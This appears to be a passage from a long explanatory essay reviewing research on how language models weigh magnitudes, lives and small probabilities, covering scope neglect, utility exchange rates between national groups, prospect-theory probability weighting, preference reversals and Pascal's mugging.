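In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, published in October 2026, Marks and Vollberg made the same comparison much more carefully. They asked ten models how it would feel to win or lose sums between 20 pence and £12 on an even bet, on a scale from -50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). They then fitted a power function to the ratings:

rating = β × amount^ρ

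Here β is the strength of the rating for £1, and the exponent ρ describes how quickly ratings grow with the amount. Making a loss ten times larger multiplies its rating by 10^ρ, so the rating also becomes ten times as strong if ρ is 1 and stays the same if ρ is 0. The rating is multiplied by 1.6 if ρ is 0.2 and by 9.5 if ρ is 0.98.

When the nine instruction-tuned models saw each sum in a separate prompt, their exponents ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. GPT-4o mini had the lowest, and at 0.01 a loss ten times as large makes the rating only 2% stronger. The tenth model, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, had an exponent of about 0.07, so the weak response to scale probably comes at least partly from the training text. This evidence is thin because it comes from a single base model, which answered an older version of the prompts.

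Two of the models, GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5, also rated the sums in two other ways. In one, the model still rated one sum at a time but could see its earlier ratings. In the other, it received all 40 gains and losses as a numbered list and rated them in a single reply. The table shows the exponents for losses, and how much stronger each model's rating became when the loss was ten times larger.

| How the model saw the losses | GPT-5-nano | Kimi K2.5 |
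|---|---|---|
| Each one alone | 0.17 (1.5 times) | 0.17 (1.5 times) |
| One at a time, with earlier ratings in view | 0.45 (2.8 times) | 0.53 (3.4 times) |
| All in one list | 0.98 (9.5 times) | 0.87 (7.4 times) |

According to its fitted curves, GPT-5-nano rated a loss of 20 pence at about -17 and a loss of £12 at about -35 when it judged each loss alone. In the list, it rated them at about -0.3 and -18. The change arose because the model treated losing 20 pence as a real misfortune only when it couldn't see larger losses.

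Marks and Vollberg found the same pattern when they replaced the bets with percentage changes in a stock's price. The exponents were between 0.26 and 0.43 for price changes rated alone, and 0.98 or 0.99 for price changes rated in a list.

A model that rates 40 sums in one list can compare them, but it may also simply spread its numbers over the scale, whatever they stand for. The version that shows earlier ratings is a better test of comparison, because the model still answers one question at a time. That version also raised the exponents, but only about halfway to the lists' level, and the runs varied widely, with some nearly proportional and others nearly flat. Comparison therefore seems to have a real effect, but the near-perfect proportionality of the lists may be partly due to their format.

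In separate prompts, eight of the nine instruction-tuned models also rated gains more strongly than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash rated gains of £6 or more at the top of the scale but losses of the same size only about halfway to the bottom. People choosing between bets usually give more weight to losses. The models' gap between gains and losses mostly shrank or disappeared when GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5 could compare outcomes, and it was largely absent when models chose between bets instead of rating them.

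These were small sums of money, and the largest was only 60 times the smallest. Nobody has shown that the same curves hold for disasters, but if they did, a disaster that killed 1,000 times as many people would get a rating about four times as strong at an exponent of 0.2, and about 870 times as strong at 0.98. A scale with fixed ends could not record proportional ratings over such a range. If 100 million deaths scored -50, 10,000 deaths would have to score -0.005.

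### Why a number is easier to judge beside another

The psychologist Christopher Hsee attributed the human version of this effect to what he called evaluability. Some features are hard to judge alone because people don't know what counts as a high or low value. In one example, people priced second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary, but among people who saw only one, those shown the smaller one offered more. People who saw only one could recognize a torn cover as a defect, but few would know whether 10,000 entries was a lot.

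A death toll, like the number of entries in a dictionary, is hard to judge on its own, while a description of a suffering child is as easy to react to as a torn cover. On this account, the number of victims is hard to use in separate evaluation (judging each option alone) and becomes usable in joint evaluation (judging several together).

It is less obvious why a language model should have this difficulty, since its training text contains plenty of information about what £12 will buy. Marks and Vollberg suggest that a model rating a single outcome relies on general patterns in how people write about gains and losses, while a model that sees several amounts can rate each relative to the others. This explanation fits the results, but they did not test it by looking inside the models or analysing their reasoning.

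Joint evaluation is also a limited remedy because it shows how the items in a list compare, but not how bad any of them is. In their lists, GPT-5-nano rated a £12 loss at about -18, while Kimi K2.5 rated the same loss near -50, the worst feeling the scale allowed. A list of ten minor accidents might likewise produce at least one alarming score. Comparison also doesn't guarantee that numbers will decide the outcome. Models that split one donation between a described child and a fund for millions still gave the child almost twice as much.

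### Advice about one river or many

People usually ask for advice about one problem rather than a list of 40, so separate evaluation is the more realistic test. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) reports a separate evaluation similar to the Atlanta bird survey. Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI advised a household of four on whether to vote for cleaner rivers and streams in exchange for a yearly tax lasting five years. The text came from a published survey of households in the Upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee river basins. The researchers varied the tax from $20 to $3,000 to estimate the amount at which a model's recommendation switched from yes to no.

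Some plans covered the watershed around the household's home, some covered a distant watershed of the same size, and some covered a region about 25 times larger that included the home. The model voted on each plan separately, so it could not compare them. The table gives the estimated yearly value of the simplest plan to a household with an income of $75,000. That plan improves water quality by one level everywhere in the area. The bottom row gives average values from the original survey.

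| | Home watershed | Distant watershed | Whole region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $1,155 | $462 | $1,463 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $1,623 | $925 | $2,066 |
| People | $316 | $165 | $300 |

Alexander and Kling conclude that these two models, the newest of the six, pass every test of scope that could be scored. To pass, a model only has to avoid valuing a larger cleanup less than a smaller one. Two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, failed in five of eight comparisons because they valued cleaning the whole region less than cleaning the home watershed within it. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes to every tax in the first round, even $3,000 a year, so its votes showed no upper limit on the tax it would accept.

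A model can pass such a test and still show severe scope neglect. Both of the newest models valued the whole region at only 27% more than the home watershed. Households do have good reason to care most about the rivers they use, and they did not value the region more highly in the original survey either. But when Claude Sonnet 5 judged the home watershed and one distant watershed separately, its values added up to $1,617, which is more than its value for the whole region. GPT-5.6 Terra's values for the two watersheds also added up to more than its value for the region ($2,548 compared with $2,066). A limited budget can't easily explain this, because $1,617 is about 2% of the household's income.

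Alexander and Kling ran the prompts about single watersheds a week before those about the region, and the companies could have changed the models in between. The dollar figures also depend heavily on the format. When asked in an earlier set of prompts for the highest acceptable tax instead of a vote, GPT-4o mini typically answered between $400 and $1,200, although it voted yes to $3,000 in 87% of cases. Alexander and Kling also never put several plans in one prompt, so they can't show whether comparison would have raised the value of the region. Still, their results make it unlikely that only old models show scope neglect when they evaluate plans separately.

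### From paired choices to a utility scale

A model can also compare outcomes without rating or pricing them. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes and asked which "implied state of the world" they would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The 500 outcomes in the main experiment ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth.

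The researchers usually asked each question ten times and presented the two outcomes in both orders. A model with no clear preference often picks the same letter regardless of which outcome it labels. GPT-4o tended to pick A in such cases, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick B. Averaging the two orders turns this bias into a 50-50 split, which the researchers treat as indifference.

To turn the choices into numbers, they used a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It assumes that the utility of an outcome, meaning how much the chooser values it, varies a little each time around an average μ with a variance σ². The probability of choosing outcome x over outcome y is then

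P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ converts the gap between the averages, measured in units of this random variation, into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of one unit gives 84%, and a gap of two gives 98%. A computer searches for the averages and variances that best reproduce all the choices. Comparing every pair among 500 outcomes would take 124,750 questions, so the program concentrates on pairs whose order is still uncertain.

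More capable models made more orderly choices. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models have coherent values. Coherence doesn't guarantee good judgement about scale, however, since a model that always preferred to save fewer people would also be coherent.

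### What a logarithmic curve means for lives

For some experiments, the researchers wrote outcomes that varied in quantity, such as different numbers of people from one country saved from a terminal illness. They estimated a utility for each outcome and then fitted a curve for each group:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

N is the number of people, ln is the natural logarithm, b sets the height of the curve, and a measures how strongly utility responds to the number. The curves often fitted very closely, and the researchers left out groups for which the fit was not as close. The curves have the same logarithmic shape that Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues proposed for psychophysical numbing in people.

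The curve alone does not show that a model neglects scope. A model with this curve still prefers saving 100 million people to saving 10 million. The distances on the scale come from how consistently the model chooses, and it may choose less consistently between 1,000 and 1,100 lives than between 100 and 200 because the first two numbers look more alike. The spacing of the test numbers can also produce a logarithmic curve if they rise by a constant factor, as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 do, and the fit places them in the right order at equal distances.

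The shape of the curve would matter if the model also used it to choose between gambles. A plan with an even chance of saving either 10,000 people or one person saves about 5,000 on average. With logarithmic utility, this gamble is worth the same as saving 100 people for certain, because ln(100) is halfway between ln(1) and ln(10,000). A model that followed the curve would therefore save 101 people for certain rather than take the gamble, giving up about 4,900 expected lives, while a model whose curve only reflected how consistently it chose might take the gamble.

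Mazeika and colleagues did test gambles, which they call lotteries. They offered each lottery as an outcome in the paired choices, estimated its utility, and compared this with its expected utility, the average utility of its possible results weighted by their probabilities. The average gap between the two was smaller in more capable models, as measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. This was also true for lotteries without stated probabilities, where the correlation between a model's exam score and its gap was -0.68. In one such lottery, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities for individual candidates, weighted by their chances.

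This result is limited evidence about how models reason about catastrophes. A model that values lives on a logarithmic scale can match expected utility closely and still consistently make choices like the one above. The average gap also wouldn't reveal whether a model rounds tiny probabilities down to zero. The utilities in the paper run from roughly -3 to 3, so ignoring a 1 in 100,000 chance of going from the best outcome to the worst would change a lottery's expected utility by only 0.00006. Giving a tiny probability far too much weight would be easier to detect, but the paper's example of a stated lottery, a 50% chance of winning $100, doesn't involve a tiny probability.

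### Exchange rates between lives

In its best-known result, *Utility Engineering* reports that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers found this by fitting a curve for each country and calculating how many lives from one country had the same utility as a given number from another. GPT-4o also valued Chinese lives above American ones, and Pakistani lives above both. In a similar experiment on religion, it would trade about ten Christian lives for one atheist life.

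The calculation sets two curves equal. If both have the same slope a, the exchange rate is

American lives per Japanese life = e^((b for Japan − b for the United States) / a)

For a rate of 10 to 1, the Japanese curve must be higher by 2.3 times the slope. The rate therefore depends on both the model's preference between the countries and how strongly it responds to the number of lives. A difference in height of 0.46 gives a rate of 10 to 1 if the slope is 0.2, but 1.6 to 1 if the slope is 1. A high exchange rate can therefore come from a mild national preference in a model that responds weakly to numbers. Scope neglect would then be much of the problem, and the headline about ten American lives would misdescribe it.

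### The dispute over wording

Soon after the paper appeared, a critic on an internet forum reran some of the experiments with the published code. The critic argued that the models might be judging the options as news about events they can't control, rather than choosing whom to save, because the prompt was about which state of the world is preferable. For example, news that an American has recovered from malaria is partly bad, because it means an American had malaria. A model could prefer the same news from Nigeria, where malaria is more common, without valuing Nigerians more.

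To test this, the critic rewrote each option to include what happens to the other group. Instead of choosing between saving 600 people from one group and saving 500 from another, the model chose between saving the 600 while the 500 die, and saving the 500 while the 600 die. GPT-4o's exchange rates moved much closer to one:

| GPT-4o's exchange rate | Original wording | Both groups in each option |
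|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Japanese lives per Nigerian life | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

The paper's lead author replied that the prompts were meant to compare states of the world, and that spelling out the other group's deaths describes different states, so the utilities should differ. If the two wordings describe the same facts, as the critic believes, the change in utilities is a framing effect. The author also pointed out that terminal illness occurs in every country, so the malaria problem shouldn't arise. In the researchers' own checks, adding that the people "would otherwise die" had made little difference.

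The critic had also found that GPT-4o mini was more likely than not to choose receiving $30 over saving a person's life, at least when the money was option B. The lead author could not reproduce this and found that the model chose to save the life more than 95% of the time. On further attempts, the critic's results varied between favouring the money and strongly favouring the life, so the example is weak evidence.

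The rerun of the exchange rates is much stronger evidence. If the original prompt already made clear that saving one group meant losing the other, as the lead author argued at one point, it is hard to see why stating this would shrink the rates so much. But there is another possible explanation besides the critic's. The new wording also puts both numbers in both options, which could increase their effect on the model's choices. That would make the curves steeper and move the rates closer to one, even if the national preference stayed the same.

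The paper's own checks do not settle the matter. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the option labels and reworded the question, and found that the utilities correlated highly across the versions. But a high correlation means only that outcomes keep roughly the same relative positions. Because the exchange rate is an exponential function of the gap between two curves, a small shift in the curves can change it severalfold. The rewordings were also mild, such as asking which option the model would "select", and did not address the ambiguity the critic found.

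A later experiment, reported in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026), had eight models answer 18 forced-choice value dilemmas again in English translation. Their average answers shifted by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each model reversed two to six of its choices, but the relations between the models changed little. Similarly, when the critic reran GPT-4o's exchange-rate test with new wording, the order of the three countries stayed the same but the ratios changed.

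The lead author accepted that a model has no single utility function, and added that letting models reason before answering had brought the exchange rates much closer to one. That effect matters for current models, which often reason by default. It also limits what can be inferred from the original figure about GPT-4o's behaviour. Another reader of the paper observed that forcing a model to choose one letter is very different from asking it for advice in a war or a comparison of charities, and that the ten-to-one rate gives little reason to expect the same ratio in those cases.

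Later retests leave the question about numbers open. An unofficial rerun with a similar method found that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still treated some racial groups very differently, while Grok 4 Fast treated them roughly equally. The rerun did not compare the two wordings. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* covers newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Each model gives a brief reason, then chooses which of two people, companies or countries it trusts more or would rather see gain influence. None of the questions includes a number of lives, so the rankings can't show whether these models would trade ten people in one country for one in another, or how much more they value saving a million people than saving ten.

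## Choices between gambles with small probabilities

Most of the outcomes in those comparisons were certain. A catastrophe is usually uncertain and often unlikely, so advice about it also depends on how much weight to give a small probability. Researchers can test how a model weighs small probabilities by asking it to choose between gambles with stated odds, so that it doesn't have to estimate them.

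### How much a 1% chance counts

Economists often describe such choices with prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to fit what people actually do. According to the theory, people convert each stated probability p into a weight w(p), and then multiply the value of an outcome by its weight instead of its probability. The standard probability weighting formula is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

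If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. If γ is below 1, small probabilities get too much weight and large ones too little. If γ is above 1, small probabilities get too little weight. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ at 0.61 for people choosing between possible gains.

At that value, a 1% chance has a weight of about 5.5%. Raising 0.01 and 0.99 to the power 0.61 gives 0.060 and 0.994. Their sum is 1.054, and raising this to the power 1/0.61 gives 1.090. Dividing 0.060 by 1.090 gives the weight. The table shows the weights of other probabilities.

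| Stated probability | Weight when γ is 0.61 | Weight divided by probability |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42% | 0.84 |
| 10% | 19% | 1.9 |
| 1% | 5.5% | 5.5 |
| 0.1% | 1.4% | 14 |
| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 0.09% | 89 |

When the probability falls tenfold from 1% to 0.1%, the weight falls less than fourfold. This is a moderate form of probability neglect. The formula can't describe people who round small chances down to zero, since it gives every possible outcome some weight.

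The first section compared a 1 in 100 chance of 10,000 deaths with a 1 in 100,000 chance of 100 million deaths. The second risk is ten times worse in expected deaths, but with the weights above it looks about 160 times worse if every death counts equally. This is an extrapolation, because the estimate of 0.61 came from gambles with no probabilities below 1%.

### Three pairs of gambles

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people in the United States the same three pairs of gambles to choose between. The pairs resemble classic problems but have new numbers.

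| Option A | Option B | Expected payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | $33.00 and $32.64 |
| 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for certain | $4,000 and $3,500 |
| 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.70 and $0.80 |

Each pair also had a version in which the amounts were losses. The models answered every question ten times with the options in each order. They had to give no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a brief mathematical explanation.

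Ge and colleagues compared people's and models' answers with those of a hypothetical chooser who always maximizes expected payoff. The choices of the leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) correlated with this chooser's at between 0.86 and 1. The correlations were below 0.5 for conversational models such as GPT-4.1, which developers train mainly for ordinary chat, and 0.14 for people.

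The conversational models also differed considerably from people. The closest match, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a correlation of 0.42 with the human answers. Conversational models often changed their choice when the options swapped places or when gains became losses. This framing effect is larger in military scenarios than in civilian ones. Reasoning models rarely changed their choice, and people were also more consistent than the conversational models.

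The figure of 0.14 understates how well people choose. Ge and colleagues suggest that it is low because they chose gambles that bring out human departures from expected value. Some of those departures also reduce the expected payoff very little. Someone who always prefers the 34% chance of $96 disagrees with the expected-value maximizer every time but gives up only about 1%.

The researchers also estimated γ from the choices with stated odds. The estimate was 0.79 for people and between 0.80 and 0.89 for six of the seven leading commercial models, which suggests that people and these models give small chances somewhat too much weight. But these estimates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for people runs from 0.01 to 2.21, and the estimate for people under another version of the formula was 0.13. For GPT-5.1, the estimate of 0.81 falls outside its own confidence interval, which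 runs from 1.14 to 1.22.

When a model always picks the higher expected payoff, its choices show only which option it prefers in each pair, and many values of γ fit those preferences. If γ is 0.81, a 1 in 100,000 chance counts for about nine times its probability, and if γ is 1.18, it counts for about an eighth. GPT-5.1's choices are therefore compatible with greatly exaggerating the chance of a remote catastrophe and with nearly ignoring it.

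### Training in mathematics

Ge and colleagues attribute the difference between the two groups to training in mathematical reasoning. Their best evidence comes from comparing versions of the same open model. Qwen2.5-7B chose like the conversational models after ordinary instruction tuning, but its mathematical version chose like the reasoning models. Two other families, Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B, showed the same difference. The two versions of each model are the same size, so size can't explain the difference.

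Olmo's developers also published versions from each stage of training after the base model. The reasoning version already chose like a maximizer after the first stage, in which it learned to imitate worked examples, and the later stages made little difference. The conversational version of Olmo-3-7B started from that same first-stage model but stopped choosing like a maximizer after further training on ordinary replies. This suggests that mathematical training is not enough by itself.

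Further training may have weakened the habit, or a model may need to reason at length before each answer to benefit from what it learned. *Sparks of Rationality* found that models made more coherent choices when they reasoned before answering, which supports the second explanation. With reasoning enabled, the small model Qwen3-4B switched sharply from a sure sum to a gamble once the gamble had the higher expected value, and it weighted outcomes almost in proportion to their probabilities.

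A few words in the prompt could override this. When researchers gave models a mildly fearful role, the models never gambled, however good the odds. This seems to match Sunstein's claim that strong emotion makes people ignore probability, but the models may just have been following instructions. In an illustration of the reasoning, a model works out that the gamble is better, then declines because the user wants it to show fear. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity instead of the prompt, fear made it more cautious, but it still responded to the payoffs.

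In the experiment by Ge and colleagues, asking for a one-sentence explanation moved most conversational models closer to maximizing expected payoff, but asking for a mathematical explanation often produced a smaller shift. The prompts mentioned the choice before the explanation, so some models may have chosen first and justified the choice afterwards.

### Records that leave out the disaster

For most real dangers, people have a record of past events instead of stated odds, and a short record usually contains no example of a rare event. An event with a 1% chance of occurring on each draw has an 82% chance (0.99^20) of being absent from 20 draws and a 37% chance of being absent from 100. If the chance on each draw is 1 in 100,000, the event is absent from 100 draws 99.9% of the time.

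A record of 100 draws without a disaster rules out little. Even if the chance of disaster were 3% on each draw, about one in 20 records of that length would show no disaster. Anyone who treats the record as complete, however, will conclude that the disaster can't happen.

Ge and colleagues tested this by replacing the stated odds with lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs. All the leading models moved away from maximizing expected payoff. The change was fairly small for the leading reasoning models and large for the conversational ones. Most of the open reasoning models also changed a lot. Many models did better with 100 payoffs than with 20. People, by contrast, came closer to maximizing expected payoff when they saw a list.

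Some of the models' apparent errors may come from chance variation in the lists. In the first pair of gambles, the $96 option has the higher average by chance in almost half of all lists of 20. A model that averaged such a list correctly would pick the option with the lower true expected payoff. The rarest outcome in the experiment had a 10% chance, so it was missing from only about 12% of the shorter lists, and the results are little evidence about events that a record is likely to omit.

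In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) had models and people learn the odds through 100 rounds of choices between a safe option and a risky one. The safe option always paid zero. The risky option usually produced a small gain but occasionally a much larger loss, or usually a small loss but occasionally a much larger gain. After every round, players saw the results of both options. The table shows how often they chose the risky option.

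| Risky option | Average per round | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually gains 1, loses 10 in 10% of rounds | −0.1 | 74% to 90% | 71% |
| Usually loses 1, gains 10 in 10% of rounds | +0.1 | 14% to 49% | 28% |

Both models and people mostly chose the option with the lower average payoff, as if they gave the rare outcome too little weight. Prospect theory predicts the opposite when the odds are stated. A person may therefore overreact to a 10% chance in a written warning but underreact to the same chance after a long run of good luck.

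The models and people reached similar averages in different ways. In the first game, the models picked whichever option had done better in the previous round 81% to 98% of the time, compared with 67% for people. After a loss of 10, the models mostly avoided the risky option for one round and then returned to it. People took the most risk three rounds after a loss and then slowly became more cautious. A model that learns like this would change its behavior only briefly after a disaster.

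Horowitz and Plonsky used GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, two 2024 models that don't reason at length before answering. The mistakes also had little effect on the score, since always choosing the losing gamble lowers it by an average of ten points over the whole game.

### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

A model's preference between two gambles can also depend on whether it is asked to choose between them or price them. In 2026 a researcher tested this with 25,920 calls to Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. The main test used 28 pairs of gambles with equal or fairly close expected values. Each pair had a safer gamble, with a high chance of a modest prize, and a riskier one, with a lower chance of a larger prize.

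In separate conversations, a model chose between the two gambles and gave a selling price for each. A model that prefers the safer gamble should also ask more for it. The researcher measured how often the answers conflicted:

inconsistency = c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v

Here c is the share of answers that choose the safer gamble, and v is the share of price comparisons in which the safer gamble gets the higher price, with ties counting as half. Suppose a model chooses the safer gamble 80% of the time, but prices it higher 30% of the time and prices the two gambles equally 10% of the time. Then c is 0.8, v is 0.35 and the inconsistency is 0.59.

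The inconsistency averaged 48.4% across the four models at the lowest reasoning setting and 30.7% at the highest. Most of it came from models choosing the safer gamble but putting a higher price on the riskier one, which accounted for 38.9 percentage points at the lowest setting and 25.4 at the highest.

When a model's choice between two options varies, some inconsistency will arise by chance, but chance can't explain most of this result. Even if the separate answers had matched as well as possible, the inconsistency would have been 34.2% at the lowest setting and 27.1% at the highest. The models also rarely gave inconsistent answers when one gamble was plainly better, so they were able to compare gambles.

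Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found the same reversal in people in 1971. A common explanation is that a question about price draws attention to the size of the prize, while a choice draws attention to the odds. This could also be true of models, or they may have learned the pattern from published examples. The experiment can't show which explanation is right.

If the reversal extended to disasters, the wording of a request could decide which danger gets priority. A model might name the likelier, smaller threat when an official asks which of two to deal with, but give a larger figure for the rarer, deadlier one when asked how much to spend on each. This is only a possibility so far, since no prize in the experiment was larger than $33.

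### Near-optimal players and unstable ones

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) were more impressed with how models gamble. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, they compared five models with 120 people in each of two gambling games. In the first, players had to learn which of four decks paid best, and all five models beat the people. In the second, players bet on whether a coin was hidden in a red or a blue box. They could see how many of the ten boxes were each color, with splits ranging from 6–4 to 9–1. Three models beat the people, GPT-4o matched them and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse.

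The models did well in the second game partly because they nearly always bet on the more common color. People staked about a quarter of their points at odds of 6 to 4 and much more as the odds improved, whereas o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 staked around 90% whatever the odds. This maximizes expected points, because a larger bet is better on average whenever the chance of winning is above half. But a model that used only which color was more common would bet the same way, so a high score is weak evidence that a model weighs probabilities well.

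Maximizing the average can also be reckless when losses carry over from one bet to the next. Someone who kept staking 90% of their savings on an even-money bet with a 60% chance of winning would gain 18% a round on average, but would almost certainly lose nearly everything. The average stays high only because of a few extraordinarily lucky players.

*Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025), by contrast, reports that models' choices are unstable. Its prompts prohibited reasoning and allowed only a label as the reply, and some expressed probabilities in words instead of percentages. These conditions make calculation harder, whereas the two models with the highest scores in the coin game both reason before they answer. The two papers' results may therefore differ mainly because the papers tested different abilities.

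Some models also become more cautious as the stakes rise. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) measured the sure sum that each model considered as good as a gamble with two equally likely payoffs. The gambles' expected payoffs ranged from $10 to $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5 valued the smallest gamble at about 10% less than its expected payoff and the largest at 24% less. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the gap rose from zero to about 8%. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash also became more cautious, while two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, valued every gamble at close to its expected payoff.

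A model that maximizes expected value with $10 at stake may therefore not do so with $10 million. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the models may be copying human caution, or that safety training may make them more careful as the consequences grow. They also found that some models refused gambles in which a bad result would trigger a stated disaster, such as the seizure of a bank, however the researchers reworded the prompt. These gambles had even odds, so it is unclear whether the models would be equally strict about a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster.

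According to the paper's figures, Claude Opus 5 was the least stable of the four models, although the text describes it as the most stable. The value it gave a gamble worth ten tokens on average moved by as much as 1.5 tokens when the researchers reworded or rearranged the gamble, while GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 hardly changed their answers.

Models' choices between gambles also probably do not predict their ordinary advice. Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tested 54 models and kept the 29 whose answers were competent and consistent enough to analyse. They compared the models' choices between gambles with their advice on dilemmas written by people, such as whether to retrain for a new career. The choices did not predict how risky the advice was, but answers to survey questions about activities such as skydiving did.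 Models often treated gambles with small stakes as arithmetic problems, which may explain why choices between these gambles were a poor guide to how the models would handle problems stated without numbers.

### The smallest chances and the largest losses

Most of these experiments used chances of 10% or more, but Fish and colleagues tested a 1% chance of winning either $10 million or $1 billion. The model advised someone choosing between the gamble and a sure sum, which was at most $120,000 for the smaller prize and $12 million for the larger. These limits are only 20% above the expected payoffs, so the questions can't measure how much a model overweights a 1% chance. At a γ of 0.61, for example, the chance of $10 million would be worth about $550,000 to someone who values every dollar equally. The overall score also averages these two gambles with three others whose chances were 20% or higher.

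*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) uses two questions from Kahneman and Tversky that involve probabilities below 1%. The first is a choice between a 0.1% chance of winning $5,000 and a sure gain of $5. The second is a choice between a 0.1% chance of losing $5,000 and a sure loss of $5. Most people choose the gamble in the first question and the sure loss in the second, as if they gave a 0.1% chance too much weight. The same tendency may explain why people buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

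None of the four largest models gave this pair of answers in 100 attempts. GPT-4 gave answers the researchers classed as rational 92% of the time and Llama 3 70B 28% of the time, while Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro never did. They grouped the remaining answers as "other", which could include gambling twice or gambling only to avoid the loss. Gambling twice would suggest only that a model is risk-seeking, while gambling only to avoid the loss would suggest that it treats a 0.1% chance as almost zero.

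These questions can't show whether a model maximizes expected payoff, because both options in each question have the same expected payoff. The four models also date from 2023 and 2024. The table compares the experiments' ranges.

| Experiment | Smallest chance | Largest possible gain | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mikaelson and colleagues | 50% | $15 million | None |
| Ge and colleagues | 10% | $5,000 | $5,000 |
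| Horowitz and Plonsky | 10% | 10 points | 10 points |
| Fish and colleagues | 1% | $1 billion | None |
| Bini and colleagues | 0.1% | $5,000 | $5,000 |

The losses in these experiments were at most $5,000 and involved no deaths. The smallest probability was 1 in 1,000, so the experiments did not test risks as remote as 1 in 100,000. The results show that many reasoning models can compare stated odds and payoffs, but not whether those models would give a remote disaster the right weight. Training models to give calibrated probabilities would not settle this either, because a model can estimate a probability correctly and still give it the wrong weight in a decision.

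### Pascal's mugging

People also disagree about how much weight to give a tiny chance of an enormous outcome. Yudkowsky described this problem in 2007 and called it Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use powers you have no reason to believe in to give you an astronomical benefit in return. You think the promise is almost certainly false, but the stranger can keep raising the benefit until, multiplied by your tiny probability, it is worth more than the wallet. Someone who always maximizes expected value would have to hand over the wallet, which almost everybody finds absurd.

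An older puzzle, the St. Petersburg game, has a similar structure. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that is the first toss, $4 if it is the second, $8 if it is the third and so on. Each possible toss adds $1 to the expected payoff, which is therefore infinite, yet people will pay only a modest sum to play. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) uses the game to test whether models' bids respond sensibly when the structure of the game changes, or only resemble human bids. A low bid can be reasonable, because the expected payoff is only about $41 if the bank has a trillion dollars to pay out.

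The same doubt is one answer to the mugger. The larger the promise, the less likely the stranger is to be able to keep it, so the expected value need not grow with the promise. This argument works well against promises without evidence, but it does not justify ignoring an asteroid whose orbit astronomers have measured.

Another answer is to limit how much any outcome can matter, so that no promised payoff, however large, could make up for a small enough probability. But near the limit, another 100 million deaths would make the outcome count as only slightly worse, which amounts to deliberate scope neglect.

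A third answer is to ignore all probabilities below some threshold. Many people treat everyday risks this way, but the result depends on the period considered. A 1 in 10,000 chance each year might fall below the threshold, but over a century it adds up to about 1%.

*Exceeding Expectations* (2018) derives a threshold from a weaker rule of rational choice, which forbids only options that are stochastically dominated. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some level. The paper compares saving one life for certain with a tiny chance of making astronomically many future lives possible. When this choice is considered alone, neither option dominates, because the certain option is more likely to save at least one life and the gamble is more likely to achieve an enormous amount of value.

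The comparison changes when it includes everything else that affects how much good or bad there will be in the world. If this background is uncertain enough, saving one life hardly changes the chance of reaching any given total, and the long shot can dominate. For astronomical payoffs, the long shot dominates only if its probability is above a threshold of roughly 1 divided by the scale of the background uncertainty. If that scale were a million lives, the threshold would be roughly 1 in a million. Below the threshold, a rational person may choose either option, however large the payoff.

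Worrying about muggers can also become an excuse for dismissing serious warnings. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. It argues that the larger a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be to justify action. One objection is that this rule would forbid almost anything that someone claimed could cause a big enough disaster. The paper replies that decision-makers have to rely on the expertise of the people giving the warning, and that the objection does not apply to artificial intelligence, where the claimed probabilities of disaster are "very far from tiny".

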